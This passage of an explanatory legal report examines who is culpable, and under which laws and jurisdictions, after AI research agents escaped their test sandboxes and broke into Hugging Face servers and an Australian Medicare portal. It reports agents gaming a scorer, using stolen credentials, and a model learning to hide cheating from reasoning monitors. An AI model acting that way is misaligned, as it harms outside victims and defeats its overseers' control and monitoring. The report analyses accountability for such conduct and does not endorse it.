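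Training can also teach a model to keep its plans out of its written reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their model often wrote openly that it was going to cheat on coding tasks. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why the July agents tampered with their commands but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were on record. This candour makes the transcripts more credible, but another developer's model, or a later one from OpenAI, might not show it.

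Outsiders also have limited access to the text. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish 30 snippets word for word, and they had to paraphrase many others. They marked some paraphrases as uncertain because they could not tell what the agent had meant.

A chain of thought should be treated like a suspect's notes, as evidence that needs support from conduct. In July, the agents' chains of thought and their conduct agreed on the main points. Agents wrote that they wanted to understand the scorer, and they searched for information about it even when they had the flag. The agent that accepted a veto on its email wrote that it would not send the message, and it seems not to have done so.

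A model's behaviour can also mislead an investigator about its intent, because changing the situation to test a motive may change something else as well. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. A likelier explanation than intent to teach is that naming C-4 made GPT-4 recognise the instructions or give more weight to avoiding harm. A naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user already had the knowledge.

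### Predicting the next step and assigning blame

For people responding to an incident, the functional sense of intent is enough. If an agent chooses its steps to reach a goal, responders who know the goal can anticipate the steps. Before any agent had working Hugging Face credentials, the agent that started the message board had noticed a restricted dataset on the site with records of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. Anyone who had read its reasoning that day could have predicted that it would be interested in sites with such records, and warned those sites. At the end of the intrusion, when Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, one agent considered creating a new access token for another service, and another decided to wait because it mistook the lockout for an overloaded server. Responders who knew this would have kept watching after the first hour without activity.

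These predictions don't depend on a view about consciousness, but they do depend on identifying the agents' goal correctly. A team that assumed the agents were stealing answers might have given them the answers and expected the intrusion to stop, even though many of them already had the answers.

Blaming an agent requires more than showing that it had a goal. Someone who blames it assumes that it could have understood why the act was wrong and acted on that understanding. Someone who punishes it also assumes that the punishment matters to it. In the July transcripts, agents could name a rule, and a few obeyed one. The transcripts do not show whether an agent that wrote about ethics and then carried on had ignored a reason it understood or had only produced the words that usually come before a decision.

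## Who is culpable when a model does the harm

Even if nobody can sensibly blame an agent, its victims will want someone to answer for the harm. Culpability is the degree to which someone deserves blame or legal sanction. The model, individual staff, the developer as a company, or the deployer that put the model to use could be culpable. It is also possible that nobody is. In July, OpenAI was both developer and deployer. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warning that an agent might do what would be a crime if a person did it, and yet "no one could be liable under current law".

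### Punishing the model

A court cannot convict a model, because a model is not a person in law. Courts do convict companies, which are not human, so legislators could make models into defendants too if they had a good reason. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch looked for such a reason in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focus on what they call hard AI crime, in which an AI system does something that would be a crime for a person and no human behind it is criminally at fault. A conviction would publicly condemn the act, which might matter to victims, and developers might take more care if they stood to lose a valuable system.

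Critics of punishing AI systems object that an AI system has no guilty mind and cannot suffer. Abbott and Sarch reply that the law already gives a company a state of mind by attributing its employees' thoughts to it, and fines it although it feels nothing. They worry more about side effects, such as pressure to grant AI systems rights once the law treats them as persons. They conclude that there is a coherent case for punishment, but that smaller changes would achieve most of the benefit. These include new offences for careless developers and a rule that every AI system must have a designated person who answers for it.

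The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks. A fine costs a company's owners money, and its managers can respond by changing how the company works, but a model owns nothing and only its developer can change it. It is also unclear who the defendant would be. Hundreds of agents in the July intrusion ran on the same research model. At least one agent refused to join the attack, and if it ran on that model too, penalizing the model would also have penalized an agent that behaved well. OpenAI's decision to deactivate the model protects the public whether or not anyone calls it a punishment.

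Companies also have an incentive to blame their software. When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about a refund, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay.

### OpenAI's staff under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

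The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal statute against hacking. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and so obtains information from it. Most elements of this offence are easy to match to the July intrusion.

| Element | Evidence from July | Could prosecutors prove it against staff? |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Agents issued the commands, and staff launched the agents | Yes, if the agents' access counts as the staff's own |
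| Accesses a protected computer, which includes almost any computer on the internet | Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers | Yes, on the same condition |
| Without authorisation | Agents used stolen credentials and exploited flaws | Yes |
| Intentionally | Staff told the agents to attack practice targets only | No, on the known facts |
| Obtains information | Agents copied source code and credentials and opened five datasets | Yes |

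*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Justice Department policy under which prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, so showing that someone ran a dangerous test is not enough. By OpenAI's account, its staff did not link their agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after it had ended. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not turn to the current CFAA to bring charges over such hacks.

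The statute's other offences do not solve the problem. One requires intent to defraud, and the only deception in July was the agents' attempt to fool a grader. Another requires someone to knowingly transmit a command and intentionally cause damage by doing so, but no staff member intended any damage.

A third offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then "recklessly causes damage". Lawyers at Ballard Spahr argue that disabling a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*). But recklessness is enough only for the damage, so a prosecutor who proved that OpenAI had ignored an obvious danger would still need to prove intentional access without authorisation.

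The same lawyers suggest that victims could sue under the CFAA on theories of recklessness or foreseeability. That route is also narrow, because a victim must show a violation of the statute, which again raises the question of whether the access was intentional, and because the CFAA expressly rules out civil suits for the negligent design of software.

### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the early internet. The program guessed passwords and used flaws in other software to get from one computer to the next. Morris meant it to spread unnoticed, and designed it to check whether each computer already held a copy. Because an administrator could fake a positive result, he made the program copy itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and computers at universities, military sites and research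 centres slowed down or crashed.

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the government had to prove Morris intended the access but not the damage. The statute then applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes loss. The court read "intentionally" as describing only the access, partly because Congress had earlier removed a second mental element from the part of the offence that dealt with damage. It upheld Morris's conviction, for which he had been sentenced to probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000.

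Bruce Schneier has compared the Morris worm with an escaped AI, and the comparison works well for the act of entering a system. The worm chose its targets without further instructions, but the court treated the access as Morris's own. OpenAI's staff likewise could not escape the CFAA merely because the agents picked the route, so the first two rows of the table are decided against them.

The comparison with Morris fails on intent. Morris wrote a program to enter other people's computers and misjudged only how fast it would copy itself. OpenAI's staff ran a test in which no agent should have reached anyone else's computer. They did not expect any unauthorised access, which is the only thing the Morris court required a defendant to intend.

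Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court let a CFAA claim proceed over a remote software update that accidentally damaged a car's systems. But Porsche had deliberately sent the update to its customers' cars, so the case has the same limit.

Morris would be a strong precedent against someone who told an agent to break into whatever it could find, if the agent then shut down a hospital that nobody had meant to target. It would also help in a case against a developer whose staff saw their agents inside another company's servers and let the run continue. OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue in June, but they had only seen agents misusing OpenAI's own package server.

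### Acting through others and failing to act

A person can commit a crime through someone who does not know what they are doing. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of poison and called it medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had not planned for the boy to give the poison. Lawyers call the boy an innocent agent. US federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes" another to do a criminal act.

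The doctrine fits a criminal who directs a model to steal source code. The criminal would be liable even though the model has no legal responsibility, and even if it took an unexpected route. But the doctrine requires the person behind the agent to have a guilty mind, and nobody at OpenAI had one in July. The intrusion differs in this respect from the Michael case, where the mother intended to kill.

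Criminal law sometimes punishes people for carelessness. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. That rule applies to food and drug law and similar public welfare statutes. It does not apply to the CFAA, which requires intent.

When prosecutors do look for a careless individual, they may settle on whoever was nearest to the machine. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they had limited control over. OpenAI's on-call staff would be obvious candidates for that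 blame. They made a bad decision in June, but other people had connected the sandboxes to a shared server and set tasks that may have been impossible.

### The company's state of mind

US federal courts attribute an employee's acts and state of mind to a company if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company can be liable even if it had prohibited the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court held a hotel company liable for a purchasing agent who had threatened a supplier against express instructions.

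At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm applied this idea to the July intrusion. He said that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the published reports, they would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession (Johnson). The agents wrote that they knew they had permission to attack only the practice target. If they had been human employees, that knowledge would be attributed to OpenAI, and after Hilton, OpenAI could not use its instructions to them as a defence.

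Imputation transfers a state of mind from one person to another. The law does not count a model as a person, so the rule does not cover models. A legislature could extend it to them, but a criminal court is unlikely to do so on its own, because courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

Prosecutors could instead try to prove the company's state of mind by combining what its employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court approved treating a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew, so that it could not escape liability by dividing up information. This would matter for OpenAI, where different teams had seen the early warning signs but the leaders who handled the July outage apparently had not grasped them. Under the court's approach, the company would be treated as knowing about all of those signs when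 it resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

Recklessness requires a decision to run a known risk, not just knowledge of it, and that decision is hard to establish when one team had the knowledge and another made the choice. The California attorney general's lawsuit, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference matters because ignoring a known warning can be reckless, while missing one is at most negligent.

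Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) notes that courts may treat defendants as knowing facts they consciously avoided confirming, and cites the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). In that case, a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying. The Court required that a defendant both believe a fact probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so weak monitoring alone meets neither condition.

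Each incident strengthens the argument that a company knew what its models could do. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an escape could plead ignorance. That is persuasive about the general risk, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the company knew of a particular unauthorised access, since knowing that some agent may break out one day is closer to recklessness than to intent.

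The difficulty comes from how legislators wrote hacking law, and it does not affect all criminal law. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter under a statute that covers neglect on ships, and to a negligent pollution offence, although nobody had intended the explosion. If careless testing of an AI agent killed someone, prosecutors could consider similar charges without proving that anyone intended the access.

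### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

British hacking law has nearly the same structure. The basic offence, in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, requires a person to intend to secure access to a program or data and to know that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not target any particular computer, so the Act would cover someone like Morris. Mishcon de Reya concluded that OpenAI did not appear to have the necessary intent, and that the law may not cover those who negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause harm online.

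Under section 3 of the Act, recklessness about impairing a computer is enough, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised. An English prosecutor would therefore face much the same obstacle as an American one. Proving a company's guilt could also be harder, since English courts have traditionally looked for the guilty mind of someone senior enough to count as the company itself.

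### Deployers and users

Many later incidents will involve a developer that sold a model and a separate business that deployed it. Alston & Bird's advisers distinguish three situations for the deployer under the CFAA. A user who tells an agent to hack is guilty in the ordinary way, with the agent treated as a tool. A user who gives a broad or vague instruction may be guilty if the intrusion was foreseeable enough to make the user a knowing participant. The deployer is hardest to convict when an agent does something that neither the deployer nor the developer expected, unless the deployer had ignored earlier warnings, switched off safety controls or knowingly granted excessive permissions.

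The user in an earlier example, who told an agent to get a document "whatever it takes", belongs in the middle. That user's culpability would depend largely on what they knew about the agent. The instruction is harmless when given to a program that can only search a filing system, but much less so when given to one that has already broken into a server.

Amazon's civil suit against Perplexity suggests how courts might approach this question. Amazon sued under the CFAA and California's equivalent because Perplexity's AI browser shopped in customers' Amazon accounts, with the customers' consent. The court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some claims, because the access had continued after Amazon expressly revoked permission. It granted an injunction, which was on hold pending an appeal when Alston & Bird described the case in July. The court did not require a human decision behind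 each visit, and that approach would also help the victim of an escaped agent. But Perplexity knew that its product was visiting Amazon and that Amazon objected. Hugging Face could not send OpenAI such a warning, because it did not know whose agents it was dealing with.

Developers and deployers will each have reason to blame the other. The developer knows how the model behaved in training, and the deployer knows what access and task it has been given. Anthropic's incidents from the same summer show how much the set-up matters. According to Cohen and colleagues, the company had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left some of its test environments connected, and the models entered the systems of three outside organisations. The models may have mistaken real computers for practice ones. A person who made that mistake would lack intent too, and the fault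 would lie mainly with whoever configured the test.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act at the start of October 2026. Hawley announced it as a plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

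A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the bill in more detail. It would amend the CFAA so that a developer commits an offence, and faces civil claims, if it meets two conditions:

- It knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking.
- It failed to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent hacking.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is lower than the recklessness standard Hawley had announced. The standard for operators, the bill's term for those who run agents, is less clear. According to 葉, operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. If "recklessly" describes the agent, courts would have to decide whether a model can be reckless. The bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general bring cases, and Murphy said executives could go to prison.

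The bill would remove the main obstacle to prosecuting a case like OpenAI's. The company knew its agents could hack because it was testing that ability, so a trial would focus on its safeguards. OpenAI could cite its sandboxes and written rules for the agents, while prosecutors could point to the shared package server, the earlier alerts and the decision to resume testing within days of a break-in that the company had not fully understood.

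Developers have to test dangerous abilities to learn about them, and sometimes have to switch off filters to do it. If a standard this low meant that a failed sandbox could lead to prison, some developers would test less and so know less about those abilities. The requirement of reasonable safeguards should protect a developer that isolates its tests properly, but a jury would judge what was reasonable after seeing the damage.

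Bailey raised a different doubt, that laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral between technologies. Legislators could address it by creating an offence of recklessly releasing any software that breaks into other people's computers, which would cover worms as well as agents and need no definition of AI. The Hawley-Murphy bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

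### Civil liability without a guilty mind

Civil courts decide who must pay for a harm or stop causing it, and they often do so without finding intent. In negligence, the victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a comparison. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

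B < P × L

Suppose pausing tests to investigate an alert would cost a developer $1 million, and a break-in would cost other people $20 million. If a careful developer would put the chance of a break-in at 10%, the expected loss is $2 million, more than the cost of pausing, so carrying on is negligent. At 3%, it is $600,000, and carrying on is reasonable. Earlier warnings raise the probability a careful developer would assign to a break-in, so Kajunju's point about repeated incidents is stronger in negligence than under the CFAA.

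The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle, because American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that lost customers when a leak drove residents out, because the leak had not caused the businesses any personal injury or property damage. Hugging Face has a better claim than those businesses, since the agents were inside its servers. But nothing was physically broken, so OpenAI could argue that the cost of rebuilding the servers is a purely financial loss.

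Under product liability, a manufacturer can sometimes be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Hawley told the September hearing that AI agents are "a product", and a separate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). However, the traditional rules apply to companies that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI had never released the research model that drove most of the intrusion. Product liability is better suited to cases where a customer has bought a faulty agent.

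Under the law of agency, an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs even if the employer was blameless. AI agents are not agents in this legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, took a similar view in a statement on liability for AI harms that it put out for consultation in early 2026. AI has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable, and nobody can be vicariously liable for it. People who develop or use it can still be liable for their own negligence.

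Under these rules, a victim has to show that a human was careless. Ohm urged Congress to remove that burden by adopting strict liability for developers. The CLAIM Act, a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care (Stanciuc). Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The law already applies strict liability to the keeper of a tiger, who must pay if it escapes and mauls someone, however sound the cage was.

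California has taken a smaller step with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. When a plaintiff sues over harm allegedly caused by AI, defendants who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). The law would have barred Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, but it doesn't make anyone liable. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another party, and plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim.

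### The suits against OpenAI

The first suit over the intrusion tests how far AB 316 reaches. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It alleges the company broke California's anti-hacking statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" someone to access it. LASST seeks no damages, but asks for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without authorisation. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

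The word "causes" helps LASST, because OpenAI plainly set in motion the events that led to the access. "Knowingly" is harder for LASST to prove. It alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control before July, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the evidence shows only that some staff had seen agents misuse the company's own systems, the court will have to decide what AB 316 adds. LASST could argue that pleading ignorance amounts to the defence that AB 316 forbids. OpenAI could answer that it is denying an element of the offence, which AB 316 leaves for the plaintiff to prove. OpenAI has the stronger argument on the wording, because AB 316 removes a defence and does not mention knowledge.

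LASST also has to explain why it can sue, because the agents hacked Hugging Face, which is not a party. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which treats breaches of other laws as unlawful business practices, and says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the hack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from an organisation protecting its mission. Such a loss may satisfy the Unfair Competition Law, but AB 316 refers to harm that AI caused "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that LASST chose to spend the money.

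California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the picture of "rogue" AI and alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed the state's investigation. The suit has two main theories:

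- **Public nuisance:** OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on computers connected to the internet.
- **Unfair competition:** OpenAI misled its users and the public about how carefully it contained and monitored its models.

Neither theory requires proof that any person or agent intended the break-in. The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove, because it depends on whether what OpenAI told the public matched what it did. Nuisance is harder because the state must show interference with a right that belongs to the public at large, and OpenAI can reply that the intrusion harmed particular companies, which can sue for themselves. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing of its dangers. OpenAI's earlier warnings could therefore matter to the nuisance claim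 too.

In its suit against OpenAI, California wants an injunction, an order to end the danger, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc (2026), *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company cited its published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for detecting misaligned agents (Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

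The complaint and OpenAI's first public statement differ on how the company discovered its loss of control, which affects culpability. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack. In July, OpenAI had credited its own security team with the discovery. If the complaint is right, OpenAI is less likely to have known of the break-in while it was happening, but its monitoring looks worse. This would weaken LASST's claim of knowing access and strengthen the state's claim that OpenAI misled people about its oversight.

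OpenAI's objection to being singled out has been weaker since 12 November, when Public Citizen and three other organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. That suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges a wider pattern of autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling on the merits in any of the three cases.

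### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias predicted this difficulty in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave to control it. The maker of a machine that keeps learning cannot predict what it will do, and often the user can't either. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

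The argument depends on how precisely a person must foresee a harm. An owner who knows that their dog bites is responsible for keeping it on a lead, even without knowing whom it will bite next. California reasons the same way in its complaint, which describes OpenAI's models as unpredictable and the attack as foreseeable. These descriptions are consistent because OpenAI could not have predicted that its agents would choose Hugging Face, but it had evidence that they looked for ways out of their sandboxes.

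Lawyers reply that a court can assign responsibility without finding intent, foresight or even fault. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes, and manufacturers pay for defective products. Congress could close the gap in compensation by making developers strictly liable. Hugging Face could then recover its losses without anyone having to examine the agents' reasoning.

Strict liability doesn't require a judgment that anyone behaved badly, so it doesn't settle who is to blame. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people want to punish someone who deserves it after a serious harm, and that capable machines will increasingly leave them without a suitable target. He saw a danger that they would then punish the wrong person. The July intrusion is a poor example of this gap, because investigators can still ask who at OpenAI saw the warnings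 and what they did about them. A better example would be a model escaping from a well-built, closely monitored sandbox when it had never tried to escape before. It could be fair to make the developer pay for the damage, but it would be hard to name anyone who deserved prison for it.

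## Which authorities and which states have jurisdiction

Holding a developer to account requires an agency with the power to investigate it and a court with the power to hear the case. Lawyers call both powers jurisdiction, and they also use the word for what one state may demand of another.

- **An agency's power to act** comes from a statute, which ties it to a subject such as crime, foreign espionage or unfair business practices.
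- **A court's reach over a defendant** depends on a person or company that is based in the court's territory, is present there, or directed its conduct there.
- **A state's rights against another state** depend on its territory and on conduct for which the other state is answerable.

When an intrusion has no known human author, officials and judges have to find another basis for jurisdiction, because an AI model is neither a person nor a state.

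### Search warrants and subpoenas

A criminal search warrant requires probable cause to believe that the place to be searched holds evidence of a crime. Investigators don't need a suspect, and the place doesn't have to belong to one. The Supreme Court held this in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), after police had searched a student newspaper for photographs of a violent protest. Between 13 and 21 July, an FBI agent with Hugging Face's logs could therefore have made a good case for a warrant to search the intruder's outside storage account, because the intrusion looked like a crime and the account was an obvious place to look for evidence.

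OpenAI's announcement weakened that case because, if nobody intended the access, there may be no CFAA crime for the search to uncover. Investigators don't have to accept the company's account of what its staff knew, and a warrant requires only probable cause, which is much less than proof. Still, stronger evidence that the agents acted on their own makes the next warrant harder to get.

A grand jury subpoena is easier to obtain than a search warrant. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court confirmed that a grand jury may investigate on suspicion alone, or to assure itself that nobody broke the law. Prosecutors could use a subpoena to get transcripts from a developer they had identified. But a subpoena orders someone to hand over evidence, usually by a later date, and doesn't let officers enter the premises and copy a machine while the agents are still running.

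Federal wiretap law raises a similar problem. A hacked company may let investigators monitor a "computer trespasser" on its network without a court order, but the statute defines a trespasser as "a person who accesses a protected computer without authorization". This covers a model's traffic only if a court treats the model's access as its operator's, as the Morris court did with the worm. The problem would rarely delay investigators during a live incident, because they would assume that a person was behind the traffic.

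Fire investigators who no longer suspect arson can still get an administrative warrant, which does not require suspicion of a crime. Federal law appears to have no equivalent warrant for searching an AI developer's test systems.

### Foreign intelligence and emergency economic powers

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government ask a special court for permission to monitor a target in the United States. The court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Foreign powers include governments, organisations that governments direct and control, and international terrorist groups. An American company running its own tests is none of these. In an emergency the attorney general may start surveillance before the court rules, but only if the facts would support a court order. In 2008 Congress added a power to collect communications without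 individual court orders, but it limited the targets to foreigners believed to be abroad.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President freeze assets and block transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property. President Obama used the Act in 2015 to authorise sanctions over malicious cyber activity from abroad. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in California and breaks into an American company does not meet the test. If it copied itself to rented servers overseas and kept attacking from there, a President could argue that a substantial part of the threat's source was now abroad, and courts seldom second-guess emergency declarations.

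The administration has also used export controls against an AI developer. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to shut off two models to users abroad for national security reasons, according to Fortune (2026). Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, describes a broader effect, writing that the company was forced to withdraw its most advanced models from public availability. She cites legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that export controls already work as a de facto kill switch. But export controls apply to transfers, either across the border or to a foreign national inside the country. They can keep a model from customers overseas, but they affect a test inside the developer's own laboratory only indirectly, for example if foreign employees receive controlled technology.

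| Power | What it attaches to | Intruder unknown | Known escape from an American laboratory, with an American victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Evidence of a probable crime | Available | Available only if someone probably had the intent that the crime requires |
| Grand jury subpoena | Suspicion of a crime | Available | Available while prosecutors have a possible crime to investigate |
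| FISA court order | A foreign power or its agent | Unavailable without evidence of one | Unavailable |
| Emergency economic powers | A threat with a substantial foreign source | Unavailable without evidence of such a source | Unavailable |
| Export controls | A transfer abroad or to a foreign national | No known exporter to restrict | Available against release abroad, but not against the test as such |

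Two of the powers in the table require a foreign connection, so the government cannot use them against a purely domestic escape, however much damage it does. Congress set those limits to protect Americans from surveillance and seizure. The government would therefore have to deal with even the worst domestic escape through criminal law, through regulators, or by asking for voluntary cooperation.

### Where a victim can sue

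OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so a California court can hear any civil claim against it, wherever the harm occurred. A court elsewhere can hear a claim only if the claim is connected to the place where the court sits. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court let California's courts hear a libel suit against two Florida journalists because they had aimed their article at California.

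It is hard to show that a developer aimed at a state when an agent picked the target. Suppose a developer in Seoul loses control of an agent, which breaks into the computer systems of a hospital in Ohio. The developer never chose Ohio, so to take jurisdiction, a judge there would have to treat the agent's choice as the developer's or find some other link, such as the developer's sales in the state. The court therefore faces the question of whose purpose counts before it reaches the merits.

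Not knowing the defendant's identity is less of an obstacle. In 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unnamed "John Does" in Virginia over a network of hijacked computers, and the court ordered more than 270 internet domains cut off. Such an order targets infrastructure, so it would work just as well if an escaped agent were using that infrastructure. But it could also harm a bystander, such as the Modal customer whose application the agents took over in July.

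Criminal courts normally need the defendant to be present. If the defendant is abroad, extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so the requirement of intent applies here too.

### Three countries under the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, is the main treaty on computer crime. Each party must make certain acts criminal and give its courts jurisdiction over them. Suppose a Canadian company runs an agent on rented servers in Finland, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers in Japan and deletes records. All three countries are parties.

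Article 22 requires a party to establish jurisdiction over offences committed in its territory. The treaty's explanatory report applies this to an attack on a computer in the territory even if the attacker is elsewhere, so Japan has jurisdiction. Finland can argue that part of the conduct took place there because the machines that sent the commands were in Finland. Canada can argue the same because staff launched the agent from Toronto. The territorial rule can therefore support claims from all three countries. The treaty also provides for jurisdiction over a country's own nationals abroad, though parties may opt out of that rule. If several parties claim a case, they are to consult one another when appropriate.

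All three countries have jurisdiction, but their claims fail if nobody at the Canadian company meant the agent to enter the hospital's system, because then no one committed an offence. Under Article 2, access to a computer "without right" is an offence only "when committed intentionally", and the articles on damaging data and disrupting systems have the same condition.

The result could vary by country, because the explanatory report leaves the meaning of intent to national law. Under German law, for instance, a person intends a result if they foresee it as possible and accept it. A developer that ran its agents knowing that they often broke out would be at greater legal risk under that standard than under the American one.

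Article 12 of the treaty covers a company whose manager's failure to supervise someone made an offence possible for the company's benefit. The offender must be a "natural person", so the article does not cover a company that failed to supervise a model. The parties' duties to help one another with evidence also depend on a criminal offence. On the first day, when a crime looked likely, police in Tokyo could ask Finland to preserve the servers' data, but they would have a weaker claim to further help once the Canadian company had explained what had happened. The United Nations' newer cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, also requires intent for illegal access.

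### The Australian Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face intrusion, an incident involving an OpenAI agent crossed a national border. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the message until the next afternoon. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that there was no evidence the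 agent had reached personal information.

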